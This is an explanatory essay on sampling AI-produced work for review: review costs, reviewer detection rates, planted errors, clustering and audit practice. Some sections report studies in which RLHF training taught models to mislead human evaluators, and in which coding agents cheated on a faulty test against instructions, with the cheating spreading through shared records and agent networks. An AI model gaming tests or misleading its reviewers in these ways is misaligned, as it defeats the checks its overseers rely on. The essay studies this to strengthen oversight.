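A sample of fixed size keeps total checking time constant only if the time per item stays the same. That time usually rises when an AI system produces longer pieces of work, but not when it just produces more of them. Reviewers also miss many errors. In recent experiments, people who checked AI-written code, answers and letters caught between a quarter and two-thirds of the faulty ones. When reviewers catch a smaller share, the sample has to be larger, but even a larger sample won't reveal errors they can't recognise.

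### The cost of a review

The time a review takes is

total time = *F* + *L* + *n* × *t*

*F* is the fixed setup time, which includes writing instructions, training reviewers and agreeing on what counts as an error. *L* is the time needed to list the population, which is close to zero if software logs every task. The rest is the number of sampled items, *n*, multiplied by the time per item, *t*.

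Suppose a review takes a fixed 40 hours plus two hours for each of 59 sampled tasks, or 158 hours in total. If the AI completes ten times as many tasks of the same length, the review still takes 158 hours because the sample stays the same size. If it completes the same number of tasks but each is ten times as long and takes 20 hours to check, the review takes 1,220 hours. The growth exponent is then 0.89, and it gets closer to 1 as tasks get even longer.

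### Whole reports, sections or single claims

The reviewer can avoid this growth if she can split a long task into parts and judge each part separately. Suppose a company has an AI system write 2,000 market reports, each with 30 pages, ten sections and 200 factual claims. Reading a report takes an hour. Comparing one claim with its source takes ten minutes, which is about the average time for a human checking task in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), a study of citation mistakes in AI research reports.

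The table shows how long it takes to check 59 items, depending on what the reviewer samples and how much of the report she has to read to judge each item. The last column is for reports with ten times as many pages, sections and claims.

| What she checks | Time per item | Time for 59 items | Time for 59 items if reports are ten times as long |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every claim in a report | 34 hours | 2,026 hours | 20,257 hours |
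| Every claim in one section | 3.4 hours | 203 hours | 203 hours |
| One claim, after reading its section | 16 minutes | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| One claim, after reading the whole report | 70 minutes | 69 hours | 600 hours |

Sampling single claims keeps the checking effort flat only if the context needed for each claim stays short. If the reviewer has to read the whole report to understand one claim, the effort grows with an exponent of 0.94, nearly as fast as if the reviewer checked everything in the report.

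Sampling claims instead of whole reports also supports a weaker conclusion. From 59 correct claims, she can conclude that at most 5% of claims are wrong, which still allows an average of ten wrong claims in each report, or 100 in each of the longer ones. That may be good enough for someone who looks up individual facts, but a single wrong claim may ruin a decision based on a whole report. In that case, the sample of claims has to grow with the length of the reports, as it did for tasks with many steps.

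A reviewer can save reading time by drawing several claims from each report. Checking five claims from each of 12 reports takes 22 hours, compared with 69 hours for 59 claims from 59 reports. But claims from the same report are often wrong for the same reason, so she may learn less from those 60 claims than from 60 drawn from separate reports.

How much context a reviewer needs to check an item depends on the kind of error. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examined papers written by nine AI research agents and found that most unsupported numbers were real values that the agent had attached to the wrong experiment, metric or run. A reviewer who only searches the agent's files for such a number will find it and accept the claim. To catch the error, she has to open the specific result that the claim describes.

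The context needed to check code may not be in the files. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes a bug that researchers planted in a function that calculates part of a yearly insurance premium. The function always divided by 365 days, but the industry's convention is to use the actual number of days. The code looks reasonable to anyone who doesn't know the convention.

Tools that reduce how much people have to read can make their checks less accurate. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI answers against source documents. They worked faster with a search tool that picked out relevant passages or an AI-written explanation than with the document alone. However, those who got the explanations relied more on the AI's answers and were worse at spotting wrong ones. The researchers suggest that directing people to the full document may improve accuracy on more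 complex checks.

### What a missed error does to the sample size

The formula for a clean sample assumes that the reviewer recognises every error in the items she checks. If she recognises only a share *s*, the detection rate, each draw reveals an error with probability *p* × *s* instead of *p*. The sample she needs at 95% confidence grows to about

*n* = 3 / (*p* × *s*)

The table gives the exact figures for a tolerable rate of 5%. The last column shows what she can still conclude if she stops after 59 clean items without allowing for errors she misses.

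| Detection rate | Clean sample needed | Error rate she can rule out after 59 clean items |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 59 | above 5% |
| 70% | 85 | above 7% |
| 45% | 132 | above 11% |
| 25% | 239 | above 20% |
| 8% | 748 | above 62% |
| 0% | no sample is enough | none |

None of these sample sizes grows with the population, so an imperfect reviewer has to check more items, but the exponent stays the same. A small population, though, may not have enough items to make up for the errors she misses. If five of 100 items are wrong and she recognises a quarter of errors, she has a 24% chance of missing all five even if she checks all 100.

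The formula uses a single detection rate, which is an average over different kinds of error. Suppose half the errors are typing mistakes, of which the reviewer catches 90%, and half break a rule she has never heard of. Her average is 45%, for which the table suggests checking 132 items. If the AI later makes fewer typing mistakes and breaks the rule more often, finding no errors in 132 items, or even 132,000, would not show how often it breaks the rule. PCAOB calls this non-sampling risk, and warns that an auditor may examine every transaction and still miss a material misstatement. Its standard adds that planning, supervision and good practice within the firm can reduce this risk to a negligible level.

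The time spent on the sample is *n* × *t*, or about 3*t* / (*p* × *s*). A slower check therefore takes less time overall if it raises the detection rate by a larger factor than it raises the time per item. It also reduces the risk from errors that a hasty reviewer would never see.

False alarms matter too. If a reviewer wrongly rejects 8% of correct items, a sampling plan that allows no errors will fail a flawless population more than 99% of the time. Correcting false alarms takes less work than finding missed errors, because a second person only has to recheck the rejected items instead of repeating the whole check.

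### How much do reviewers of AI work catch?

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) observed 36 people with at least basic Python skills as they supervised a coding agent. Each participant completed six short tasks. In two of them, the agent's code had a silent defect, which passed the automatic checks but broke one of the written requirements. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

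Of 71 silent defects, the participants recognised 32 (45%) and fixed 28 (39%). Most of them did try to check the code:

- In 65 of the 71 cases, the participant did more than run the required checks.
- In 40 cases, they examined a risk that was relevant to the task.
- In 35, they produced evidence that exposed the defect.
- In 30, they understood what the evidence meant. They fixed two further defects without a targeted test.

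In one task, the code was supposed to add up a member's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. A participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would see a balance other than zero. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work might not reveal the defect. Participants fixed 75% of the defects in this task but only 8% in the hardest one.

The programmers' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had fixed a defect. For 79% of the defects they failed to fix, they rated their confidence that the solution met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was a better guide. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the defects they fixed and 5.8 minutes on the rest, although part of that difference is probably the time it takes to repair a defect after finding it. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners fixed 17%.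 Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

Detection rates are similar for answers found on the web. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked employees of a large technology company to judge whether a web-browsing agent had answered questions correctly. In one study, 12 people recognised 39% of wrong answers when they saw the agent's steps as a flowchart, 52% with a cited summary, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They spent five to nine minutes on each wrong answer. On correct answers, which make up most of a good population, they took 54% longer with the list than with the flowchart, but their detection rate for wrong answers was 67% higher with the list. By the formula above, checking with the list would take slightly less time in total, though the study was small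 and used different questions for each display.

The researchers then built an improved display and tested it on 12 new people, using answers from GPT-5. Going by the published averages, participants recognised 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display. The new display helped them find those errors faster, in 230 seconds instead of 271, but it also made them more confident when they accepted a wrong answer, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6.

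Professional knowledge doesn't guarantee a high detection rate. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors, according to PCMedProject's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. For each error, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to address it adequately. The detection rate was therefore 25% to 35%, assuming that physicians adequately corrected every error they noticed and none that they didn't. The medical reference service epocrates, summarising the results, reports that the physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited and that 75% of them considered the drafts safe. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that all but one physician sent at least one reply containing an error.

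Reviewers can do much better when they know what the text should say. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, one AI draft described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who edited the draft removed the false details, and the one who didn't was the least experienced.

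Laboratory results may also exaggerate the harm in ordinary work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studied a company that had told its programmers to double their output. In the seven days after submitting an AI-written change, programmers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix than after submitting other changes. They were also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature, so they seem to have been busier in general, and the remaining difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers call this result suggestive because they couldn't link each fix to the change that made it necessary. The result is also weak evidence about the detection rate, because it counts only fixes for bugs that someone noticed.

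### Training that makes errors harder to see

The detection rate can fall while the AI's error rate stays the same. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) showed this with small models that are now long out of date. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly, usually with a second model that imitates their ratings.

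The researchers had people judge answers from the same model before and after such training. For questions about a long text, 35 evaluators had three minutes per answer. For programming problems, ten students had ten minutes and could run their own tests. The training barely improved the answers, but evaluators accepted many more of the wrong ones. The table also gives the size of the clean sample that each detection rate would require at a tolerable rate of 5%.

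| Task and source of the ratings | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training | Clean sample before | Clean sample after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions, ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% | 101 | 171 |
| Questions, ratings from a public chatbot site | 46.7% | 70.2% | 111 | 200 |
| Programs, two simple tests in place of ratings | 29.6% | 47.9% | 84 | 114 |

The evaluators put slightly more effort into checking programs from the trained model, spending 558 seconds instead of 540 and writing slightly more tests. But the trained model's faulty programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the evaluators wrote. When the researchers rewarded a model for correct answers instead, its wrong answers misled people far less often.

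A reviewer who kept her sample at 59 would have found fewer errors after the training and might have concluded that the model had improved. Wen and colleagues warn developers about this because developers usually guard against it by reading a few examples, and they are as easy to mislead as anyone else. The study's evaluators worked under tight time limits, so the figures may be too pessimistic for reviewers with an hour per item.

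### Measuring the detection rate with planted errors

A reviewer can't count the errors she missed, but a colleague can estimate *s* by planting errors in the sample. The colleague copies some correct items, inserts one known error into each copy and mixes the copies in without telling her which they are. The share of planted errors she finds is the estimate.

This estimate also comes from a sample, so it is uncertain. If she finds 45 of 50 planted errors, she has caught 90% of them, but she can only be 95% confident that her detection rate is at least about 80%. At 80%, she needs 74 clean items for a tolerable rate of 5%. She also accepts a 5% risk of error in the detection test and another 5% in the sample, so the combined risk could reach 10%. The 50 planted errors nearly double the number of items she reads, but that number doesn't depend on the size of the population, so it belongs in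 the fixed cost. Someone has to repeat the test whenever the model, the kind of task or the reviewers change.

Planted errors may be easier or harder to find than real ones, and the result depends on which errors the colleague chooses to plant. In *The Specification as Quality Gate*, AI reviewers found anywhere from 0% to 100% of planted bugs, depending on how much knowledge of the field each bug required and which model did the checking. Real errors have often gotten past the AI's own tests, so they may be harder to find than ones a colleague invents.

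People also check more carefully when they expect traps. After three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their solutions had done. The share of silent defects that participants fixed then rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. One participant said the results made them suspect "a trap in the questions". Practice may account for part of the improvement. Still, if a company tells reviewers that it has planted errors, it may measure a detection rate that they reach only when they are looking for planted errors.

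Real errors are also rarer than planted ones. In this experiment, two-thirds of the tasks contained a defect, and the visible failures seem to have kept people alert only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure is weak evidence because it comes from only six people. If the effect is real, a reviewer who sees one fault in 50 items will catch a smaller share of faults than a test with many planted errors suggests. Planting errors regularly might then raise the detection rate as well as measure it.

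A company can check its estimate of a reviewer's detection rate against real errors by giving the same items to two reviewers who work separately. If the second reviewer finds ten errors and the first found eight of those, the first reviewer's estimated detection rate is about 80%. This estimate is probably too high, because both reviewers will tend to find the obvious errors, and an error that neither can recognise isn't counted.

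### Errors that aren't in any sampled item

A reviewer can't find a fact missing from a summary by sampling the summary's claims, just as an auditor can't find an unrecorded debt by sampling recorded ones. PCAOB also gives the example of sales that a company forgot to enter, which the auditor can find by starting from the shipping documents and checking whether each shipment appears in the accounts. IAASA requires auditors to obtain evidence that the population they sample from is complete.

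Omissions appear to be more common than hallucinations (statements with no basis in the original data) in AI-written medical notes. Asgari and colleagues had clinicians examine 12,999 sentences, and the results were 1.47% hallucinations and 3.45% omissions, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* reports that Grolleau and colleagues (2026) found hallucinations in 2 of 100 summaries written by Gemini 2.5 Pro and omissions in 25. Not every omission is a mistake. The 50 emergency department drafts left out six items, but physicians writing the same notes by hand left out those items 58% of the time.

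To test for omissions, the reviewer needs a second sample from a different frame. For code, she can draw requirements from the specification and check whether the code meets them. For a medical summary, she can draw entries from the patient's record and check whether the summary covers them. If one entry in ten belongs in the summary, she has to draw about 590 to get 59 relevant ones, although she can dismiss most of the others quickly.

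Often no such list exists, as when an agent searches the web and nobody knows all the sources it should have found. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study, people asked an agent how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Six times the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of the six people noticed. A participant in the last study said of the agent's search, "I can only check like certain facts if they're right or wrong." The detection rate for such omissions may be close to zero unless the reviewer does the search herself.

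Checking claims one at a time also misses contradictions between them. A report may put a market at €4 billion on page 3 and €6 billion on page 27, and both claims will pass if each has a genuine source. A report with 200 claims contains 19,900 pairs, and one with 2,000 claims contains about two million, so comparing every pair takes about 100 times as long when the report is ten times as long. Checking a random sample of 59 pairs doesn't solve this. Even if the sample contained no contradictions, it would rule out only a contradiction rate of 5% or more, which is about 1,000 pairs in the shorter report.

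Reading whole reports for consistency and checking single claims for accuracy is more practical than checking every claim. In the market report example, reading 59 reports takes 59 hours and checking 59 claims in their sections takes another 16, compared with 2,026 hours for checking every claim. The reading time still grows with the length of the reports, and a reader is less likely to remember page 3 when she reaches page 270. Sorting the claims by subject would bring the two market sizes together, but only if the person sorting them recognises that they describe the same market.

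### How often professional auditors fall short

Auditors have training, supervision and legal duties that most reviewers of AI work lack, and regulators still find fault with many of their audits. The regulators' inspectors select some finished audits and check whether the auditor had enough evidence for her opinion. The *Survey of Inspection Findings 2025* (2026) by IFIAR, an association of audit regulators, combines results from 52 countries and territories for the six largest audit networks. It reports that 35% of the inspected audits of listed companies had at least one significant deficiency, up from 26% in 2022 but below the 47% of 2014. Thomson Reuters' *Global audit regulators report slight rise in inspection findings in 2025 survey* gives the count as 292 of 836 audits.

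Results within the US vary widely. The figures below for individual large firms and the Big Four come from Ho and Flook's *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (2026). The average for all inspected firms comes from Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025), and the brokerage figure from Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

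| Audits that the PCAOB inspected | Year of inspection | Share with deficiencies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Big Four | 2023 | 26% |
| Big Four | 2024 | 20% |
| Big Four | 2025 | 8% |
| Grant Thornton | 2025 | 33% |
| BDO USA | 2025 | 34% |
| All inspected firms, average | 2024 | 39% |
| Auditors of brokerage firms | 2025 | 66% |

A deficiency means that the auditor did too little to support her opinion. The accounts may still be correct, so these percentages don't measure how often auditors miss errors. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), from an industry body, cautions that inspection findings aren't intended as a comprehensive assessment of a firm. The rates also don't describe audits in general, because the PCAOB mostly picks risky ones to inspect. Still, they make it hard to assume that supervision and good practice reduce non-sampling risk to a negligible level.

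The sharp fall for the Big Four is hard to interpret. EY, whose rate dropped from 28% to 5% in a year, credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. George Kramer, a lawyer who spent 12 years in the PCAOB's general counsel's office, puts the probability that chance explains the Big Four's improvement at 1 in 14,000. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), he suspects that the regulator has become more lenient, but concedes that any explanation is speculative because the process is confidential. The published rate is the true rate multiplied by the share of deficiencies that inspectors recognise and the regulator leaves in the report. If 20% of the inspected audits were deficient in both years, a fall in that share from 100% to 40% would produce the same drop, from 20% to 8%.

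## Do errors that cluster or share a cause invalidate the sample?

Errors that cluster or share a cause don't invalidate the sample, provided the reviewer draws single items at random and wants a conclusion about work that already exists. One AI system's errors often share causes, but 59 clean items from its finished work are as strong evidence about that work as 59 clean invoices from many different clerks would be about theirs. Shared causes are a problem when the reviewer draws items in groups, or when she wants to know about one particular project or about work the system hasn't done yet. They can also save her time, because one error may lead her to many others.

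### Why clustering doesn't matter for finished work

Suppose an AI system completed 1,000 tasks and got 50 wrong. The errors may be scattered through the year, or the system may have misread a tax table one afternoon and got 50 tasks in a row wrong. A reviewer draws 57 tasks at random. Her chance of missing every error is the share of all possible 57-task samples that contain none of the 50 wrong tasks. That share depends on how many tasks are wrong, but not on where they are or what caused the errors, so it is just under 5% in both cases.

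This is design-based inference, which treats every item as fixed, either right or wrong, and only the draw as random. Neyman developed it for survey sampling in 1934, according to *On the Foundations of the Design-Based Approach* (2025). Model-based inference treats the items themselves as random. The statistician assumes that some process produced them and reasons from a model of that process. If the process produces errors in clusters and her model leaves that out, her conclusions will be wrong.

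Clustered errors don't spoil a random sample. The belief that they do comes from mixing up the two approaches, and it was common among geostatisticians, who study things like soil and ore. Soil samples taken close together tend to be alike, so many concluded that they couldn't use classical sampling theory, which they thought required independent data. De Gruijter and ter Braak (1990), in *Model-Free Estimation from Spatial Samples*, called this view "both false and unfortunate". They asked readers to imagine repeatedly drawing two random points from the same field and plotting the first value against the second. The plot would show no pattern, however patchy the field, because the position of the first point doesn't influence the position of the second.

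In *Design-based, model-based, and model-assisted approach for sampling and inference*, Brus simulated this with 1,000 pairs of points and found no correlation. When he fixed two points ten metres apart and generated 1,000 different fields from a model, the values were correlated. He lists papers and textbooks that still get this wrong. Some claim that correlation makes the usual formula overstate the uncertainty, and others claim that it makes the formula understate it.

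Design-based inference is usually the better choice for describing a large population. Hansen, Madow and Tepping (1983) preferred it for large, well-designed surveys because a wrong model can't invalidate it and it loses little precision, according to *Discussion of "Calibrated Bayes"* (2011). The argument seems even stronger for AI work, since nobody has a reliable model of how an AI system's errors are related.

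The reviewer does have to draw each item separately. Auditors often take items at regular intervals instead, and then the arrangement of the errors matters. Suppose she checks every 20th of the 1,000 tasks, from a random starting point. She can't miss a run of 50 bad tasks, because any 50 tasks in a row include at least two that she checks. But if the system fails on every 20th task, the error rate is also 5%, and she has a 95% chance of missing every error, because only one of the 20 possible starting points leads her to the bad tasks. De Gruijter and ter Braak warn about such regular patterns. In Brus's patchy field, which had no such cycle, regular samples gave more precise averages than random ones.

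### What checking in groups costs

A reviewer can save reading time by drawing whole tasks and checking every step in them, but if the steps of a task tend to be right or wrong together, the later steps mostly repeat what the first ones showed. The design effect measures how much this costs. For groups of equal size, it is approximately

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

where *m* is the number of items in each group and ρ is the intra-class correlation, the share of the total variance that lies between groups. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) credits the formula to Kish's work on surveys in 1965. If ρ is 0, steps from the same task are no more alike than steps from different tasks. If it is 1, every task is either right throughout or wrong throughout. At an error rate of 5%, a ρ of 0.2 means that when one step is wrong, any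 other step in the same task has a 24% chance of being wrong too.

The effective sample size is the number of checked items divided by the design effect. It is the number of separately drawn items that would give the same precision. A reviewer who checks 20 tasks of 50 steps each reads 1,000 steps. If ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 10.8, so those 1,000 steps give the same precision as about 93 separately drawn steps. The table shows how the effective sample size changes if she reads fewer or more steps in each of the 20 tasks.

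| Steps read in each task | Steps read in total | Design effect | Effective sample size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| 5 | 100 | 1.8 | 56 |
| 10 | 200 | 2.8 | 71 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 10.8 | 93 |
| 500 (in longer tasks) | 10,000 | 100.8 | 99 |

A task never counts for more than 1/ρ independent steps, which is five here, however many of its steps she reads. To get an effective sample larger than 100 steps, she has to draw more tasks.

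Checking several items per group can still be worthwhile if each group takes a long time to understand. In the market report example, checking five claims from each of 12 reports took 22 hours, but with ρ at 0.2, those 60 claims are only as informative as 33 claims from separate reports. To match 59 claims from separate reports, the reviewer needs to check five claims from each of 22 reports. This takes about 40 hours, compared with 69 hours for one claim from each of 59 reports. If the reports are ten times as long, her best plan is to check about 15 claims from each of 15 reports, which takes about 188 hours instead of 600. Over that tenfold increase, her hours grow as report length to the power of about 0.67, instead of 0.94 with one claim per report. For even longer reports, the exponent moves back towards 1 because she still has to read some of them in full.

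These savings depend on knowing ρ, and a clean sample contains no information about it. Estimating ρ from earlier errors takes many groups. *GYROval* (2026), a test of the cultural values in language models' answers, cites a standard minimum of about 50 groups for estimates that allow for clustering. With 11 to 20 groups, tests that should raise a false alarm 5% of the time do so 8% to 12% of the time. Even a good estimate of ρ gives only an approximate limit, because putting the effective sample size into formulas for counts of failures is a first-order heuristic, according to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026).

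A reviewer who doesn't want to guess can treat each task as the sampling unit. If all 1,000 steps in her 20 tasks were correct, she has 20 clean tasks and can conclude with 95% confidence that no more than about 14% of tasks contain an error. Using the design effect, she would have put the limit at about 3% of steps, or at 0.3% if she had ignored the grouping.

Election auditors have to be this cautious because someone may have put the errors where they are hardest to find. Out of all the ways of spreading miscounts over the precincts that would change the winner, the method in *Conservative statistical post-election audits* uses the one that makes the evidence weakest, so it needs no assumption about correlation. But checking whole batches requires reading far more ballots than checking single ones. For a 1% lead in Connecticut and a 5% risk of letting a wrong result stand, Fuller and colleagues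 report that auditors who check whole batches must read over 500,000 ballots, about 30% of all ballots cast, while auditors who compare single ballots with the scanners' records need about 1,200.

The difference is a factor of more than 400. Fuller and colleagues' formulas multiply the number of ballots to read by the average batch size, weighted towards larger batches. This multiplier equals the design effect when ρ is 1, where a whole batch gives no more information than a single ballot. Officials still often choose batches or polling to avoid searching an unsorted bin for each ballot.

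### A low overall rate can hide a ruined project

Suppose an AI system has worked on 1,000 projects with 100 tasks each. Every task in one project is wrong and all other tasks are right, so the error rate is 0.1%. A random sample of 59 tasks has only about a 6% chance of including one from the failed project, so the reviewer will probably find no errors and conclude that at most 5% of all tasks are wrong. Her conclusion is correct, but she has missed that one client's whole project failed. If the same 100 errors were spread over 100 projects, the sample would look much the same, but no client would have more than one bad task.

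Brus recommends design-based sampling for estimating the average of a whole population or a few of its parts, and model-based methods for mapping where values are high or low. A reviewer who wants to find ruined projects without relying on a model has to check at least one task in every project. Clustering reduces the number of tasks she has to check in each. If every task in a ruined project is wrong, one check per project is enough to find it, or 1,000 checks in all. If only half its tasks are wrong, she needs five checks per project to cut the chance of missing it to 3%. Her work grows with the number of projects, just as an auditor's work grows with the number of customers when each needs a separate conclusion.

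### Conclusions about work that doesn't exist yet

A random sample of January's tasks supports a conclusion only about January. If the company installs a new version of the model in February, or starts sending it contracts instead of emails, the February tasks are a new population and the reviewer needs a new sample. A company that changes its model every month would need 12 samples of 59, or 708 checks a year, whether it completes a hundred thousand tasks or a hundred million. Frequent updates can therefore add more reviewing time than a large increase in volume.

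She could avoid drawing a new sample by assuming that the same process produces the errors in both months. This is model-based inference, where clustering matters even if she drew every item separately. Brus considers the effective sample size "perfectly correct" for conclusions about the process behind a population, but not about the population itself. For example, if January's tasks came from only a few clients, even checking every task would give her only weak evidence about how the system does with clients in general.

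People who test AI models are usually in this position, because they want to know how a model will do on questions nobody has asked yet. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applied this part of statistics to language models at a time when researchers often ignored it. As *GYROval* explains, Miller argued that several answers to the same question aren't independent, so researchers should average the answers to each question and calculate the standard error from those averages. Software now makes such corrections easy. For example, *evalci* (2026), a library for comparing models, estimates uncertainty by resampling whole groups of related answers instead of single ones.

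The correction for clustering can be large. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention by name, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. Answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.258, which gives a design effect of 5.9, so the 2,400 answers carried about as much information as 407 independent ones. For *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), De Silva, Patel and colleagues generated 6,690 multiple-choice questions about repairing industrial equipment from 118 rules written by experts. They put the effective sample size at about 130, barely more than the number of rules. With an effective sample that small, they couldn't tell the top three models apart.

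Safety tests have the same weakness if testers generate prompts from templates. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* gives the example of 25 prompts per template with a correlation of only 0.1 within each template, which reduces the effective sample to about 29% of its nominal size. The developers who checked 3,000 outputs and found no failures could then rule out only failure rates above about 0.34%, rather than above 0.1%.

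Correcting for clustering hardly matters when the groups are tiny. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examined people's choices between chatbots' answers on the Arena platform, where the same prompt rarely appears twice. Allowing for correlation within prompts left the uncertainty practically unchanged.

None of these corrections helps if the test items differ systematically from the work to come. In another simulation, Brus took most of his measurements where the values were high, in a field generated with a mean of 10. He then mapped the field with a standard method that statisticians call unbiased, and the map was too high by 0.48 on average. The method is unbiased only on average over all the fields that the statistical model could have produced, so it doesn't correct for a lopsided choice of points in one particular field. Similarly, an AI model may do well on questions that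 testers thought of and badly on those that customers ask.

### Tracing a shared cause

IAASA requires auditors to investigate the nature and cause of each error they find. If several errors have something in common, such as a location, product line or period, the auditor may identify every item in the population with that feature and test them all.

Suppose a reviewer checks 124 of 100,000 AI-completed tasks and finds three errors, one more than her plan allows. All three involve dates in the American format, with the month first. She searches and finds 2,000 tasks with such dates. She will find far more errors per hour by checking these than by drawing more tasks at random, and correcting those errors may bring the number that remain within her limit.

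She can't use the remaining 121 tasks in her sample to prove that, however. She set the American dates aside because the errors were there, so the rest of the sample is bound to look clean. Anyone who compares three errors for long enough will find something they share. To show that the other 98,000 tasks meet the 5% limit, she should draw a fresh sample of 59 from them.

The number of tasks to correct also grows with the total, even though the sample size doesn't. Ten times as many tasks would mean about 20,000 with American dates. If a simple program can convert the dates and rerun the tasks, the reviewer needs to check only a small sample of the results. If each affected task needs human judgement, or if the model is likely to repeat its mistake when it redoes them, the effort of correcting them grows in proportion to the total.

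### One test for a program

When a shared cause guarantees the same result every time, a single check can be enough. PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 2*, since replaced, gives the example of a company whose software matches customers' payments to their accounts every day and lists the payments it can't match for an employee to follow up. The auditor tests the employee's work by redoing the follow-up for 25 of the daily lists, but tests the software by following just one payment through the system, because a computer operates "in a systematic manner". In design-effect terms, ρ is 1 for payments that the program handles in the same way, so checking a second payment of the same kind would add nothing.

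She still has to test each kind of case. In another of the standard's examples, a program should pay an invoice only if it matches an order and a delivery. The auditor tries to record a delivery without an order, pay an invoice twice, exceed the allowed difference of 10 pieces or $1,000, and pay a supplier who isn't on the company's list. The program rejects each attempt, and one attempt of each kind is enough. The number of tests therefore depends on the number of rules in the program, not the number of invoices.

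The current US standard, PCAOB's *AS 2201*, goes further and lets auditors rely on a test from an earlier year, which it calls benchmarking. The auditor needn't repeat the test if she verifies that the automated control hasn't changed since she last tested it, the company's general controls over program changes, access and computer operations are effective, and she keeps testing those general controls. Benchmarking works best for stable software that the company can't modify. The auditor has to establish a new baseline from time to time.

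An unchanged program may still start to fail if something around it changes. The PCAOB notes that a program that calculates interest may depend on a table of rates, so an error in the table makes the result wrong. It also describes a control designed for files with only positive amounts, which stops working once someone enters negative ones.

### Why one test isn't enough for a model

A company can freeze a language model, as it can a program, by refusing all updates. An auditor can read a program's documentation and list the cases the program treats differently, but nobody can write such a list for a language model. The model may behave quite differently on two tasks that look alike to a person, or on two attempts at the same task.

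De Silva and colleagues tested this by reversing the conditions in their maintenance questions, so that the original answer became wrong. The leading model still chose that answer 63% of the time. When another version of the test offered up to ten possible answers instead of four, the leading model's score fell by 13.8 points from 73.6%. A correct answer to one question was therefore weak evidence about a question that differed in only one respect. For a model, ρ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on which tasks we count as similar.

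The model's surroundings can also be a shared cause of errors, like the table of interest rates. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. Most of the agents got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. Their instructions forbade them to cheat by writing code just to satisfy the test, but they could submit honest code that failed or report the fault. When agents running the model gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 94% cheated once the record contained a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work.

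The model and the rule against cheating were the same in each case. An auditor who had tested one agent alone and confirmed that nobody had changed the model would have had no reason to expect the 94%. Models also differ. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. When the planted honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. When the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share was only 12% by then. Overall, 44% of agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

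The experiments in which Vaid changed only what an agent could see are stronger evidence of copying than the comparison between neighbours, because the choice of problem may also have affected that comparison. But the experiments don't show how often cheating starts or spreads in the agent teams that companies use. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and all the agents in the networks used the same model.

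If cheating does spread like this, a random sample of all the finished submissions is still valid, because each submission is equally likely to be drawn no matter who copied whom. With 30% of agents cheating, 59 random submissions would almost certainly include several cheats, although the reviewer would still have to recognise the cheating in code that passes the tests. If she had sampled only the first round, she would have found a rate of about 11%, well below the later rate. And if she read the work of one agent and its six neighbours, she would be sampling a single cluster, and might see a lot of cheating or none.

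The same clustering helps her once she has found a cheat. An agent with a cheating neighbour was more than 20 times as likely to cheat as one without, so the neighbours' work is the obvious place to look next. Rejecting the cheat may not be enough to prevent more cheating. In a separate experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the shared record, and 34% of the agents who then saw it also cheated. Deleting the code might prevent this, but Vaid leaves that test to future research.

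## Do deliberately placed errors defeat the sample?

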